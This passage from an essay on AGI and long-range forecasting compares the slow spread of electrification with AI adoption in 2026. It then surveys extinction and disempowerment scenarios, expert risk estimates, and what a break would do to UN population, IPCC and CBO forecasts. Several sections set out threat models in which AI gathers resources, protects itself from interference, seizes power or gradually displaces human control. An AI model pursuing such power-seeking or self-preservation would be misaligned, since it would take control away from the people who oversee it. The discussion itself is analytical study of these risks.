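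Factories change even more slowly. In 2017 Brooks reported seeing factory computers that still ran Windows 3.0, released in 1990, because they did their one job reliably. Most factories, including new ones, use programmable logic controllers. Manufacturers introduced these in 1968 to replace electrical relays, and engineers still program them as if they were relays. One major manufacturer told Brooks that it aimed for three software upgrades every 20 years. In *Deployment at scale takes decades*, Brooks describes a contribution he made 40 years earlier to a field now central to drones and mobile robots, which took 30 years to start becoming practical.

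When a reader suggested that these cycles were getting shorter, Brooks called this the "this time is different" mistake. But the shortening may itself be a historical pattern. Epoch AI's *After the ChatGPT Moment* finds that people have adopted successive technologies more and more quickly. Brooks also gives no dates for the technologies he thinks took more than 50 years to reshape the economy, so readers can't check when he started counting.

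### How factories adopted electricity

Both sides cite electrification more than any other historical case. According to Inc42's *AI And Electricity*, electric power went on sale in 1882, and most of the basic technology existed by the early 1890s. Yet electricity supplied only 5% of industrial power in 1900. Its share reached 53% in 1920 and 78% in 1930.

In a steam-powered factory, one large engine turned long shafts, and belts carried the motion from the shafts to each machine. Many owners at first replaced the engine with a large electric motor and kept the shafts. That saved some fuel, but every machine still had to stand where a belt could reach it. The big gains came when each machine had its own motor. Owners could then arrange machines in the order of the work, stop one without stopping the others, and build lighter, single-story factories. American manufacturing productivity surged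 in the 1920s, about forty years after the first power stations.

Factory owners had good reasons to delay switching to electricity. They had already spent a great deal on working steam plants, and few engineers knew how to design a factory around small motors. Cheap power also depended on new generating stations and cables. The need for new infrastructure delays AI less. The *Anthropic Economic Index report* (2025) notes that AI runs on existing digital infrastructure and that people can use it by typing or speaking, without special training.

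Steam was slower still. The IMF (2025) cites the economic historian Nicholas Crafts, who found that steam's gains came only after 1830, some sixty years after James Watt patented his engine. One reason is that a technology used in a small part of the economy adds little to overall growth. If steam-powered industries make up 2% of an economy and become 10% more productive in a year, the whole economy gains only 0.2%.

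The economist Paul Krugman thinks electrification is a good example but that others deserve equal weight. The productivity boom from information technology in the 1990s and 2000s ended disappointingly early, and the great boom after the Second World War did not come from radically new technology. A slow start therefore doesn't guarantee large gains later. Electrification is also only one case, and a biased one, because historians study it for its success.

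### What companies and consumers had done by 2026

The US Census Bureau regularly asks a large sample of businesses whether they use AI. The question used to cover only the production of goods or services but now covers any business function, so the older, lower figures aren't comparable with the new ones. *Preparing workers for an uncertain AI future* (Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis, 2026) reports that the share of businesses using AI, as measured by the new question, rose from 18% to 22% in eight months.

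We can compare that pace with electrification by assuming that adoption of both follows an S-shaped curve, on which the odds of adoption (users divided by non-users) grow by a constant percentage each year. The odds for AI grew about 46% a year, compared with about 17% for electric power between 1900 and 1920. If AI adoption stayed on this curve, half of American firms would use it by about 2030 and nine in ten by about 2035.

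However, the electricity figures measure how much of industry's power was electric, while the Census counts a firm that occasionally uses a chatbot as an adopter. By the same rule, a steam-powered mill with one electric lamp would have counted as electrified. Working hours are a better comparison. In his 2025 talk, Narayanan said that 40% of American adults used generative AI, but for only 0.5% to 3.5% of work hours. He estimated that this raised labour productivity by 0.125 to 0.875 percentage points, which implies that people are about a quarter more productive while using AI. By this measure, AI in 2025 was roughly where electricity had been in 1900. The share of hours is probably higher now, because these figures predate the spread of AI agents.

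Use within a single company can be just as shallow. *Barriers to GenAI Integration During Large-Scale Agile Transformation* (2026) reports figures from 260 people at one organisation. In its product and technology unit, 91% used AI but only 47% used it daily. In interviews, staff repeatedly described adoption as individual and largely uncoordinated, and said informal opinion leaders often mattered more than official guidance. This resembles the factories that bought an electric motor but kept the shafts built for steam power.

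*The state of AI in 2026* (McKinsey, 2026) found that 40% of companies with revenue above $1 billion were scaling up their use of AI agents, compared with 27% a year earlier. The share of companies reporting any effect on operating profit stayed at 37%. These are managers' own reports, and a flat share could hide larger gains at the companies that already had some. Profit is also a poor measure of what AI contributes. If every company in an industry cuts its costs by the same amount, competition may force them to pass the whole saving on to customers.

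Demirer, Musolff and Yang traced AI's effect from the programmer to the finished product. MIT Sloan's *AI boosts worker productivity* (2026) reports that AI raised coding activity by up to 180% but software releases by only 30%, and that downloads did not rise to match. At the top of that range, programmers did more than twice as much coding per release as before. Testing and deciding what to build may now take up most of the time, or the extra code may not be worth much. Either way, a forecast of useful software based on the amount of code would have been far too high.

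Consumers have adopted AI much faster than companies. Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *How fast are individuals and firms adopting AI and related technologies?* found that 62% of Americans surveyed in May 2026 said they used generative AI, three and a half years after ChatGPT appeared. That is hard to reconcile with Brooks's minimum of 20 years for software to spread, unless spreading means changing how businesses work. Some professions have also adopted AI quickly. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* says that coding assistants became widespread among software developers within one to four years of release.

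Revenue has grown faster than any of these measures. The leading AI companies' combined annualised revenue grew more than tenfold in the two years after ChatGPT's release, according to Epoch AI. OpenAI's passed $20 billion in 2025 (Sherwood News, 2026, *OpenAI's ARR reached over $20 billion in 2025*) and had topped $40 billion by August 2026 (The Business Times, 2026, *ChatGPT maker OpenAI's revenue run rate tops US$40 billion*). It roughly doubled while the share of American firms using AI rose by about a fifth. Much of the money comes from consumers and from abroad, but the contrast suggests that existing users are buying far more, which a count of adopters would miss. However, some customers may be paying for experiments that they will later abandon.

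### Which delays could AGI remove?

All these delays occurred when skilled people were scarce. Sarma and colleagues describe the view that sufficiently advanced AI could adapt to each organisation, learn on the job and solve its own deployment problems. AGI could redesign an office around itself, which an electric motor could not do for a factory.

Many of the obstacles that companies report are of this kind. The *International AI Safety Report* says that small and medium-sized businesses, which employ 60% of the world's workers, lack technical expertise and find integration too expensive. OECD's *The goals and practices of institutions supporting the diffusion of artificial intelligence* lists poor data, a shortage of AI skills, and managers who can't see what AI would do for them. *The Deployment Wall* (2026) cites research showing that most failures happen during implementation, after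 an organisation has decided to adopt a technology. An AI system that could learn a company's software, clean up its records and train its staff would remove much of this work. Copies could then apply the lessons from one company at thousands of others.

Brooks wrote that to change how a factory's controllers exchange information, consultants spend weeks working out what is already there and designing a new arrangement, and then tradespeople rewire the hardware. AGI could do the consultants' part in hours, but people would still have to do the rewiring until robots improved.

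Two hypothetical companies must each get through several delays, one after another, before they have fully reorganised their work around AI. The table gives the length of each delay in years.

| Source of delay | Accounting firm | Car factory |
|---|---|---|
| Deciding to trust the system | 1 | 1 |
| Connecting it to old software and records | 3 | 2 |
| Training staff and redesigning jobs | 3 | 2 |
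| Legal approval | 1 | 2 |
| Construction and new machinery | 0 | 5 |
| Total | 8 | 12 |
| Total if AGI cuts integration and training by 90% | 2.6 | 8.4 |

The accounting firm cuts its time by two-thirds and the factory by less than a third, so an average from past technologies would be wrong for both.

Some delays in law and physical trials would remain even with AGI. A drug trial that has to follow patients for five years would still take five years, although better computer models might reduce the number of drugs that need a trial. Narayanan makes the related point that computation limits people in chess but not in most tasks. Medical research is limited by a lack of knowledge, and researchers have to get much of that knowledge from experiments. AGI could draft a new licensing law overnight, but legislators would still have to agree to pass it, and courts would need real cases before anyone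 knew who was liable for an AI system's mistakes.

Trust depends partly on evidence that takes time to collect. Under a standard statistical rule, showing with 95% confidence that a system fails less than once in 10,000 cases requires about 30,000 cases without a failure, and showing that it fails less than once in a million requires about three million. A large hospital group might see 30,000 patients in a few weeks, so the delay could be short for common tasks, though it could last years for rare disasters. Replacing the system with a new model would weaken the evidence already collected.

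New companies could also avoid the slow work of conversion, because a company run mainly by AI from the start would have no staff to retrain and no old software to connect. *Recursive technology, non-recursive adoption, and Schumpeterian displacement* (2026), a blog post, relays an argument from the trading firm Citadel Securities that AI which improves itself will not spread as fast as it improves, because institutions are slow to change. "Schumpeterian displacement", named after the economist Joseph Schumpeter, means that new companies drive out old ones. If companies run mainly by AI began with 1% of a market and doubled their share every year, they would have 64% after six years, even if no established company changed.

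This weakens Brooks's explanation for his longest time scale. He writes that reshaping an economy takes "essentially a human lifetime" and hints that the match with a lifetime is not a coincidence, presumably because people rarely abandon the habits they started with. A company with few human employees has far fewer habits to overcome, although its customers and regulators still have theirs.

Newcomers can displace existing organisations only where they can enter the market. A new translation agency needs little more than computers and customers, while a new hospital needs a building and a licence. Nobody can set up a rival air traffic control service or tax office. An economy could therefore contain AI-run companies that reorganise themselves every month and public agencies that still take ten years to replace a computer system.

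## Would humans still be present after AGI?

Even an economy of fast AI-run companies and slow public agencies would have people in it, as customers, owners and voters. Some writers think humans could one day be gone, but they mean very different things by this, and only some of those outcomes depend on AGI.

| Outcome | Cause | Timing | Does it need AGI? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone now alive has died | Old age | By about 2150 | No |
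| Humanity dies out before AGI | A pandemic, a war, an asteroid | Any time until AGI | No |
| People merge with machines or give way to them | Brain implants, copied minds, machine "descendants" | Probably over decades | Merging doesn't; being replaced does |
| AI kills everyone | AI systems with goals that conflict with human survival | Possibly soon after superintelligence | Yes, or something close to it |
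| People survive but no longer run the world | Machines replace them in work, culture and government | Years or decades | It could begin earlier |

Brooks predicted only that people now alive will die before AGI arrives. Such deaths change few forecasts because demographers already account for them. A forecast of the world's population in 2098 assumes that most people alive in 2026 will have died and that others will have been born.

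Humanity could also die out before anyone builds AGI. In *The Precipice* (2020), Toby Ord estimated that natural events such as asteroid strikes have about a one in 10,000 chance of destroying humanity or its long-term potential within a century. He put the chance for engineered pandemics at about one in 30. If the pandemic risk stayed constant, the chance of such a catastrophe would be 0.3% before 2034, 2.4% before 2098 and 9% before 2300. The later AGI arrives, the more likely humanity is to have died out first. Every forecast about people would then fail for a reason other than AGI.

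### Successors, merged minds and copies

In *Mind Children* (1988), the roboticist Hans Moravec welcomed the replacement of humans by intelligent machines, which he described as humanity's descendants. People would benefit from the machines' work for a time and then fade away, like ageing parents, while the machines went out into the universe. Others could call this extinction. Whether it would be a loss depends largely on whether the machines were conscious and whether people had agreed to it, and population statistics would not measure either.

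Moravec also described how a person might join the machines. A robot surgeon simulates a thin layer of an awake patient's brain on a computer, and the patient compares the simulation with the original tissue. When the patient notices no difference, the surgeon removes that layer and starts on the next, until the whole mind runs on the computer. No single step seems to end the person's life, so perhaps the whole operation doesn't either. But small losses can add up without being noticed, as may happen when people slowly lose their memory.

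Martine Rothblatt, who founded a movement that promotes such technologies, told IEEE Spectrum that people will no longer die, because their computerised versions will insist that they are still alive. Their insistence would be weak evidence of survival, since any accurate copy would say the same whether or not the original person had survived.

Kurzweil expects people to merge with AI. He told the magazine that this is the best way to keep AI safe, and that machines will enter our bodies and brains because they keep getting smaller. But if an implant worked a thousand times faster than its owner's brain and made 99 of every 100 decisions, the owner would still be counted as human, while the implant's goals would determine most of what they did. Merging keeps people in charge only if the human part can overrule the machine part and has time to do so.

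Robin Hanson's book *The Age of Em* (2016) is about emulations, or "ems", which engineers would make by scanning a particular human brain in fine detail and simulating its cells on a computer. An em could do whatever intellectual work its original could, so it would count as AGI. Companies could copy it like any other file, and Hanson expects this to push wages down to the cost of running a copy. If a skilled em costs $6,000 a year to run and an employer pays it $60,000, someone will make more copies and offer them for less, until the wage is close to $6,000 and humans who need more than that for food and rent can't compete for the work.

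Hanson told IEEE Spectrum that humans would have to retire but would own most of the capital, which would grow as fast as the economy. If output doubled every month, savings of $10,000 would become about $41 million in a year, but someone with no savings would still have nothing. Hanson says only that humans would get rich "collectively", so how many prospered would depend on who owned what at the start. His scenario might leave forecasts of the human population accurate but make every forecast of human wages wrong.

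### The argument that AI would kill everyone

The best-known argument that AGI could cause human extinction comes from Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014). Bostrom argued that intelligence and goals can vary independently, so a system could be brilliant at pursuing something of no value to people, such as making as many paper clips as possible. He also argued that such a system would still try to gather resources and keep itself running, which he called instrumental convergence. If it could overcome human resistance, people might die because it had covered their farmland with factories, or because it killed them to prevent them from interfering.

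Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue that superhuman AI built with present methods would kill everyone. According to International Business Times' *Five Leading AI Experts Warn Superintelligence Could Kill Humans*, they think that nothing limits AI to human-level ability, and that engineers grow neural networks instead of designing them and can't inspect their plans. They also think that the goals developers specify in training will stop mattering once a system can rewrite itself. This last claim is hard to reconcile with the usual argument that a capable system would protect its goals from change, because a system that had acquired the intended goals would have a reason to keep them. Their argument is stronger if training never quite produces the intended goals.

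The philosopher Joe Carlsmith broke a similar argument into six steps in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2022). He gave a 65% chance that building powerful AI systems able to plan and act would be feasible by 2070, and an 80% chance that people would then have strong incentives to build them. He gave a 40% chance that safe versions would be much harder to build than unsafe but attractive ones. If so, he gave a 65% chance that some systems would seek power in very damaging ways, a 40% chance that this would end with humanity losing all power, and a 95% chance that such an outcome would be an existential catastrophe. Multiplying these gives about 5%. Raising both of the 40% estimates to 70% would give 16%, so moderate disagreement about two steps can roughly triple the result. Carlsmith later raised his overall estimate to more than 10%.

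His final event is a loss of power, and an AI system that took over might leave people alive. The computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber told IEEE Spectrum that most advanced AI systems would be more interested in space than in Earth, whose biosphere gets less than a billionth of the Sun's light. Such systems would give up very little in the long run by sparing the Earth. However, they would probably build their first factories on Earth, where the materials and power stations already are. People could also build a rival system, which would be a reason at least to disarm them. People could therefore plausibly survive a takeover if the systems valued human life even slightly, but Schmidhuber's point gives little reason to expect survival if they didn't value it at all.

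### Estimates of the risk

AI Impacts has asked AI researchers about extinction in several of its surveys. In the 2023 survey, reported in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, it asked different groups one of three versions of the question. One asked how likely advances in AI were to lead to human extinction or a "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment" of humanity. Another specified that the cause was human inability to control advanced AI, and the third added a limit of 100 years. AI Impacts repeated the question in December 2024.

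In its 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, the Forecasting Research Institute studied a narrower event, human extinction caused by AI before 2100. Experts and superforecasters exchanged arguments for months to try to change one another's minds. The median AI expert still thought such an extinction about eight times as likely as the median superforecaster did (Karger et al., *Forecasting Existential Risks*, 2023).

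The institute later surveyed its regular expert panel in May and June 2026. Its *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* covers a catastrophe in which AI causes the deaths, within five years, of more than 10% of the people alive at the start of that period. In the "slow" scenario, AI is only a capable assistant, while in the "rapid" one it matches or surpasses the best humans at intellectual and physical tasks by 2030.

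*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports how a Harvard audience answered a question adapted from the AI Impacts survey.

| Who answered | Event | Median estimate |
|---|---|---|
| 1,321 AI researchers, 2023 | AI causes extinction or severe disempowerment, at any time | 5% |
| 661 AI researchers, 2023 | The same, through human inability to control AI | 10% |
| 655 AI researchers, 2023 | AI causes extinction or severe disempowerment within 100 years | 5% |
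| AI researchers, December 2024 | AI causes extinction or severe disempowerment, at any time | 10% |
| AI experts, 2022 tournament | AI causes extinction by 2100 | 3% |
| Superforecasters, 2022 tournament | AI causes extinction by 2100 | 0.38% |
| Expert panel, 2026, slow progress | AI catastrophe kills over 10% of people by 2100 | 2% |
| Expert panel, 2026, rapid progress | AI catastrophe kills over 10% of people by 2100 | 10% |
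| Harvard audience, before the event | Extinction or severe disempowerment from "unimpeded" AI | Between 40% and 60% |

The forecasts differ partly because they cover different events. A researcher who gives extinction a 1% chance and permanent disempowerment a further 9% should answer 10% in the AI Impacts survey but 1% in the tournament. The 2026 panel forecast an event that could leave nearly 90% of humanity alive, so its figures for extinction would presumably be lower.

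The panel's estimate is five times as high with rapid progress as with slow progress. Two people who agree about how dangerous AGI would be may therefore disagree about the total risk because one of them doesn't expect AGI soon.

The wording of survey questions affects the answers in ways that logic can't justify. Extinction through loss of control is only one way AI could cause extinction, yet researchers' median estimate for it was higher than for extinction through AI in general. *Thousands of AI Authors* cites a related study in which college graduates' estimates of AI risk differed by a factor of nearly a million, depending on how the researchers asked. Those who saw the odds of other rare events as examples gave far lower answers. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* reports criticism that AI Impacts' framing itself promotes the idea of AI as an existential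 threat. The objection is reasonable, but it doesn't establish which wording gives the most accurate answer.

The rise in the AI Impacts median from 5% to 10% overstates the change in researchers' estimates, since the mean rose only from 16.2% to 18.3%, according to Portfolio. People tend to answer in round numbers, so the median can double when a few of them move from 5% to 10%. In 2023, between 41% and 51% of researchers gave at least 10%, depending on the question's wording, and in 2024 the share across all wordings was 51%.

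The estimates also depend on who answers. Only about 10% of the people AI Impacts invited in 2024 responded, and staff of the leading AI companies were probably underrepresented. The Harvard audience had chosen to attend an event about the risk. In 2023, researchers who had thought more about AI risks tended to give higher estimates. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) found that many AI experts know little about the main ideas in AI safety. Learning the arguments might raise people's estimates, or people who are already worried might be more likely to study them.

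Individual estimates are even harder to compare. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment work at Anthropic, puts the chance of extinction from AI within ten years above 10%, according to the L.A. Times' *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* (2026). Geoffrey Hinton told the BBC that 10% in a decade was "not an unreasonable estimate", but also said that nobody knows how to estimate it. *Will AI kill us all---or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026) cites Geoffrey Irving, formerly of Google DeepMind and OpenAI, who gave about 50% without a date. It also cites a report that Marcus Williams of OpenAI gave 70% within three years if governments don't regulate AI and companies don't coordinate a slowdown. The unconditional risk could be much lower even if that figure is right.

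Surveys about AI "catastrophe" may concern events far less severe than human extinction. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 272 experts judged 18 of 24 AI risks more than 10% likely to have catastrophic outcomes by 2030 if nothing changed. The examples of a catastrophe were more than a million deaths, about one person in 8,000, or a loss of more than $100 billion, which might involve no deaths.

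### How people could lose influence without a disaster

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, argue that humanity could lose control of its future even if no AI system ever rebelled. Their argument has six steps:

1. Economies, states and cultures now serve people fairly well, but nothing guarantees that they will continue to.
2. People keep them that way partly through deliberate acts, such as voting and choosing what to buy, and partly because these systems can't run without human work and thought.
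3. As AI replaces human work and thought, both kinds of influence weaken.
4. Where a system already rewards harmful results, AI can pursue those rewards more effectively than people did.
5. Losing influence over one system makes it easier to lose influence over others, as when companies use their profits to shape the law.
6. If these losses go far enough, people can no longer command resources or affect outcomes, and may eventually be unable to keep themselves alive.

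The second step matters most, because people rarely notice influence that comes from being needed. A government that orders soldiers to fire on a crowd needs them to obey, and many revolutions have succeeded because soldiers refused. If machines did the soldiers' work, that safeguard would disappear even if the law stayed the same. Similarly, a state that collects most of its revenue from workers has a reason to keep them healthy and educated, even if its leaders care nothing for them.

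Competition explains why people might allow this. A company that insists on human approval for every decision may lose customers to one that doesn't, even if the managers of both would prefer to stay in charge. *Who's in Charge?* (2026) predicts that people working alone will first have to compete with teams of humans and AI assistants. If these teams win because they are faster, and they let their assistants' values shape the work, much of the economy's output could drift away from what people want while humans are still doing part of the work.

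Kulveit and colleagues distinguish relative from absolute disempowerment. Suppose people start with all of an economy's income, which then grows by 2% a year for them and 10% a year in total. After 30 years they have 1.8 times their original income but only about a tenth of the total, so they are richer but much less powerful. The loss becomes absolute if AI-run companies bid up the price of land and electricity until people can't afford enough food and housing.

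Oil states are a partial test of whether governments that depend less on their citizens' work still look after them. *Position: Token Taxes Can Mitigate AI's Economic Risks* (2026) warns that states which tax AI instead of workers would lose their incentive to do so, as in Venezuela, Saudi Arabia and Oman, where it claims that most citizens live in abject poverty. That is not true of Saudi Arabia or Oman, which spend part of their oil money on their citizens. But both give citizens little say over who rules them, so they are better examples of relative disempowerment. Norway was already a stable democracy when it found oil, and has remained one. So a state's need for its citizens' work isn't the only thing that keeps it answerable to them, although Norway still needs workers, and a state with AGI might not.

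Most pensioners do no paid work, yet governments in rich democracies spend heavily on them, partly because they vote. *How to Count AIs* (2026), a law paper that proposes a type of corporation for AI agents, similarly argues, in reply to Kulveit and colleagues, that people will keep the power to vote, elect representatives and regulate AI, and could redistribute the gains from automation. This argument holds only if elections still decide policy and humans remain the electorate. In one scenario in *A Taxonomy of Omnicidal Futures Involving Artificial Intelligence* (2025), robots become legal persons and soon outnumber humans as both consumers and voters.

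*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) points out that accounts of gradual disempowerment assume uninterrupted progress in AI. This assumption needs defending, because people who were losing their incomes might block data centres or vote for strict limits while they still had the power to do so. Kulveit and colleagues' argument is therefore strongest if people remain comfortable until it is too late to object.

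*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) counts handing over decisions to AI as permanent disempowerment only if people have no realistic way to regain their influence. A city that lets AI run its traffic lights hasn't permanently lost control if engineers can switch back to the old controllers. If the old equipment is gone and no engineer understands the new system, the council may still have the legal right to take back control but no practical way to do it.

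### Reasons to expect people to remain

People decide what AI to build, and they can still stop building it. In June 2026, the US government ordered Anthropic to suspend foreign nationals' access to two of its models. Shortly before the order, the Forecasting Research Institute asked experts and superforecasters how likely the United States, the United Kingdom or the European Union was to restrict the initial release of an AI system on safety grounds by 2030. The median answer in both groups was 50%. This is good evidence that governments can act against companies, but much weaker evidence about whether anyone could control a superintelligence that a company had already built.

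Markets may also favour safe machines. Rothblatt is confident that computers will be friendly because there is "no market" for a bad robot. Customers reject products that harm them, but they often buy products that harm other people, and armies want weapons. A system could also behave well only until its buyers could no longer replace it.

Some work may stay with people because customers want a person to do it. AI Impacts told its survey respondents to ignore tasks for which being human is intrinsically an advantage, such as serving on a jury. People still watch human chess champions, although computers have beaten them for decades. If a richer society spent much more of its income on human teachers, carers and performers, wages for that work could rise even after machines could do it. But customers need money to pay for such work, so this demand protects people only if they own capital or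 receive a share of its income.

Property law would also protect people, as Hanson expects, for as long as courts and police enforced it against far more capable machines. The machines might support the law themselves if they needed secure contracts with one another. However, they could have such contracts without respecting human property, much as colonial powers kept treaties among themselves while seizing other people's land.

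Slow change would give people time to notice and correct mistakes, which would make a sudden takeover less likely to succeed. Slow change helps less against gradual disempowerment, because each step may look sensible at the time. For example, if a ministry hands one more decision to AI every year, there might never be a year when stopping seems worthwhile.

### What each outcome would do to forecasts

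| Outcome | Human population | Wages | States |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone now alive dies of old age | As forecast | No effect | New generations of voters |
| Extinction from any cause | Zero | None | None |
| Merging | Depends on who counts as human | Depend on who can afford to merge | Must decide who is a legal person |
| Emulated minds | Could match the forecast | Fall towards the cost of running a copy | Must decide whether copies can vote |
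| Gradual disempowerment | Could match the forecast for decades | Share of total income shrinks | Elections continue but decide less |

A small risk of extinction barely changes the most likely forecast. Suppose a demographer expects about 10 billion people in 2100 and then accepts a 5% chance that humanity will have died out. The average forecast falls to 9.5 billion, but the median hardly moves, and a finance ministry would have no reason to change its pension plans. Under gradual disempowerment, by contrast, the population might match the forecast exactly while the pension plans failed, because the government no longer had to listen to the people it had promised to pay.

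## Which present-day forecasts would fail, and which would hold?

A ministry planning pensions for 2060 needs to estimate how many people will be alive, how much they will earn and what the government will owe. Official agencies forecast all three. The United Nations' *World Population Prospects 2024* projects the world's population to 2100. The Congressional Budget Office (CBO), which advises the US Congress, projects the economy and the federal budget ten years ahead and federal debt to 2056. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) uses scenarios of growth and energy use to 2100.

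| Forecast | Furthest year | Does it allow for AI? | Assumption most exposed to AGI |
|---|---|---|---|
| UN population projections | 2100 | No | Birth and death rates follow patterns seen since 1950 |
| IPCC climate scenarios | 2100 | None includes AGI | The economy grows at familiar rates |
| CBO outlook | 2036, or 2056 for debt | Yes, as a small boost to productivity | Output grows by about 1.8% a year |

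### Population

The United Nations expects the world's population to rise from 8.2 billion in 2024 to about 10.3 billion in the mid-2080s, then fall slightly. This was still its forecast in 2026, according to *Die Weltbevölkerung wächst*, a report by the German news agency dpa-AFX. In the report, the demographer Frank Swiaczny suggests that automation and AI could help ageing countries cope with a shortage of workers, but he does not discuss how AI could change the number of births or deaths.

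To project fertility, the United Nations (2024) fits statistical models to each country's record since 1950 and generates 2,000 possible paths for countries where the long decline in births is still under way. It bases the later part of each path on 39 countries and territories where fertility fell very low and then recovered a little. For that group, it expects an average of 1.62 children per woman in 2100, with a 95% interval of 1.33 to 1.85. A population needs about 2.1 to replace itself, so each generation would be 63% to 88% as large as the one before.

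None of those 39 countries has had AGI. The United Nations acknowledges an "implicit assumption" that the conditions behind falling fertility will persist, and names women's education and contraception as the main ones. AGI could change other conditions that affect fertility. Parents who no longer needed jobs might have more children, or fewer people might form couples because they preferred the company of machines. We can't say whether the forecast would be too high or too low.

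Population changes slowly. About 62 million people die each year, which is less than 1% of everyone alive, so if nobody died for ten years, the population would be only about 8% larger than otherwise. Births are also partly settled in advance, because most of the women who will have children over the next two decades are already alive. The United Nations attributes about 1.4 billion people, or 79% of the growth it expects by 2054, to today's youthful age structure. If AGI arrived in 2034 and caused no catastrophe, the forecast for 2054 could still be roughly right, but the forecast for 2100 would be less reliable because errors would have two more generations to accumulate.

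### Climate and public debt

For its most recent full assessment, the IPCC used five "shared socioeconomic pathways", which describe how population, income and energy use might develop this century. Even in the fastest-growing pathway, world output rises only about 15-fold by 2100, or roughly 3% a year. If AGI raised growth to 30% a year, output would rise that much in little more than ten years. Emissions could then exceed those in every pathway if the new factories burned coal, or fall below them if AGI made clean energy very cheap.

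The physical part of a climate forecast is much more likely to hold than the part about emissions. Climate scientists estimate that every trillion tonnes of carbon dioxide emitted warms the planet by about 0.45°C. AGI could change how much people emit, or help them remove carbon dioxide from the air, but it couldn't change how the gas absorbs heat. A forecast of warming in 2080 could therefore fail even if the estimate of warming per tonne remained correct.

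In its February 2026 outlook, CBO (2026) expects productivity to grow slightly faster as more businesses adopt generative AI. AEI's *The Congressional Budget Office’s Updated Projections* (2026), a think-tank commentary, puts the increase at 0.1 percentage points a year, which would make the economy about 1% larger after ten years.

CBO projects that federal debt will rise from 101% of GDP in 2026 to 120% in 2036 and, according to AEI, 175% in 2056. Suppose the forecast proved accurate until AGI arrived at the end of 2034, and output then grew by 30% in each of the next two years instead of 1.8%. By 2036 the economy would be 63% larger than CBO expects, and the same debt would be about 74% of GDP rather than 120%.

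The debt would change. Harris, Mehrotra and Overcash (2026), in *Can AI restore fiscal sustainability in the US?*, estimate that a once-in-a-generation rise in productivity could cut the annual deficit from about 6% of GDP to 2%. But they find that five other possible effects of AI could together cancel more than half of that improvement: people could live longer and draw pensions for more years, displaced workers could need support, income could shift from wages to more lightly taxed capital, interest rates could rise, and an AI arms race could increase defence spending. Even so, GDP growth affects the deficit far more than any other variable in their model.

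In another study, former CBO director Douglas Elmendorf and others consider a harsher case in which many people lose their jobs permanently and nearly all income goes to owners of capital. According to The Center Square, a news service, debt in that case would still be lower in 2056 than in CBO's baseline, at about 126% of GDP instead of 175%. So if AI speeds up growth, the official debt forecast is probably too high. That conclusion depends on governments continuing to tax the owners of capital, who would by then have far more money to spend on lobbying.

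In *CBO's Current View of the Economy From 2026 to 2028*, CBO (2026) explains that its forecasts aim for the middle of the range of likely outcomes *under current law*. If Congress introduced a tax on AI companies, the debt could therefore differ from the forecast without CBO having made a mistake. The outlook also depends on no technology transforming the economy, but a reader can easily miss this because CBO doesn't list it as a condition.

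### What AGI could not easily change

About half of the radioactive caesium-137 in today's nuclear waste will have decayed by 2056, whether or not AGI is developed. A forecast of how much caesium will be in storage is less secure, because engineers with AGI might find a cheap way to destroy it sooner. Forecasters can usually derive limits and rates from physical laws, but the amount of something also depends on what people or machines do with it.

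Processes already under way can set similar limits. The world can't have more 30-year-olds in 2056 than babies born in 2026. No invention could raise that limit unless copied minds were counted as people, though a war or a pandemic could reduce the number who reach 30. Planners can therefore rely on today's births, plus an allowance for migration, to work out the most school-leavers or pensioners a country could have in a given year.

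Other forecasts would not necessarily fail. Genewein and colleagues caution that even superintelligence might not be able to cure ageing, upload human brains or restore the pre-industrial climate. Someone who claims that AGI would overturn a forecast of life expectancy needs a reason to think that longer lives than forecast are biologically possible.

### Adding the chance of a break

Forecasters often give a 90% interval, a range they expect to contain the true value nine times out of ten. If they built it from past data, the 90% normally holds only if no break occurs. Suppose there is a 30% chance of a break before the target year, and a break would always push the true value outside the range. The interval would then contain the true value only 63% of the time (0.7 × 0.9).

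A break might also leave the forecast intact, as with population in 2054. If *p* is the chance of a break and *c* is the chance that the interval contains the true value despite it, the true coverage is

(1 − *p*) × 0.9 + *p* × *c*

| Chance of a break | True coverage if a break always ruins the forecast | True coverage if it does so half the time |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 85.5% | 88% |
| 30% | 63% | 78% |
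| 60% | 36% | 66% |

If a break has a 5% chance of happening and would always ruin the forecast, a forecaster can keep a 90% interval accurate by widening it to cover 94.7% of the outcomes possible without a break. That takes about 18% more width if errors follow a bell curve. If the chance of a break is 30%, even an interval that covers every outcome possible without one will be right only 70% of the time. The forecaster then needs a second range for the world after the break, or has to admit that they can't give one.

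CBO's *The Economic Outlook for 2026 to 2036 in 17 Slides* (2026) gives about a two-thirds chance that growth in nominal GDP, which includes inflation, will average between 2.7% and 5.1% a year from the end of 2024 to the end of 2036. If there were a 30% chance of a break from trend, and a break always pushed average growth outside that range, the chance would fall to 47%. But a late break might not have that effect. If growth averaged 3.9% until the end of 2034, it would have to exceed about 11% in both remaining years to push the average above 5.1%. If AGI arrived in 2034 and spread as slowly as Narayanan and Kapoor expect, average growth would stay within the range.

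The value of *p* is the chance that AGI arrives in time multiplied by the chance that it causes a break if it does. A forecaster who puts these at 50% and 60% should use 30%. Someone who is certain that AGI will arrive but gives it only a 30% chance of causing a break in time should use the same figure, even though the two forecasters disagree on both estimates.

### When forecasters expect AGI

The first of those judgements depends on when AGI arrives, and the leading forecasts differ widely. On Metaculus, a website where anyone can enter a prediction, the combined forecasts in July 2026 were 2028 for "weakly general" AI and 2032 for the first general AI system.

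| Forecast | What the AI must do | Middle estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Metaculus, July 2026 | Pass a set of tests, including one of conversation | August 2028 |
| Metaculus, July 2026 | Pass harder tests, including assembling a model car with a robot | October 2032 |
| Scott Alexander | Be able to do 90% of knowledge-work jobs | 2034 |
| AI Impacts survey, December 2024 | Beat people at every task, at lower cost | 2042 |
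| Forecasting Research Institute panel, 2026 | Outperform top professionals in every mainly non-physical job | 2050, if it happens before 2100 |
| AI Impacts survey, December 2024 | Beat people in every occupation, at lower cost | 2098 |

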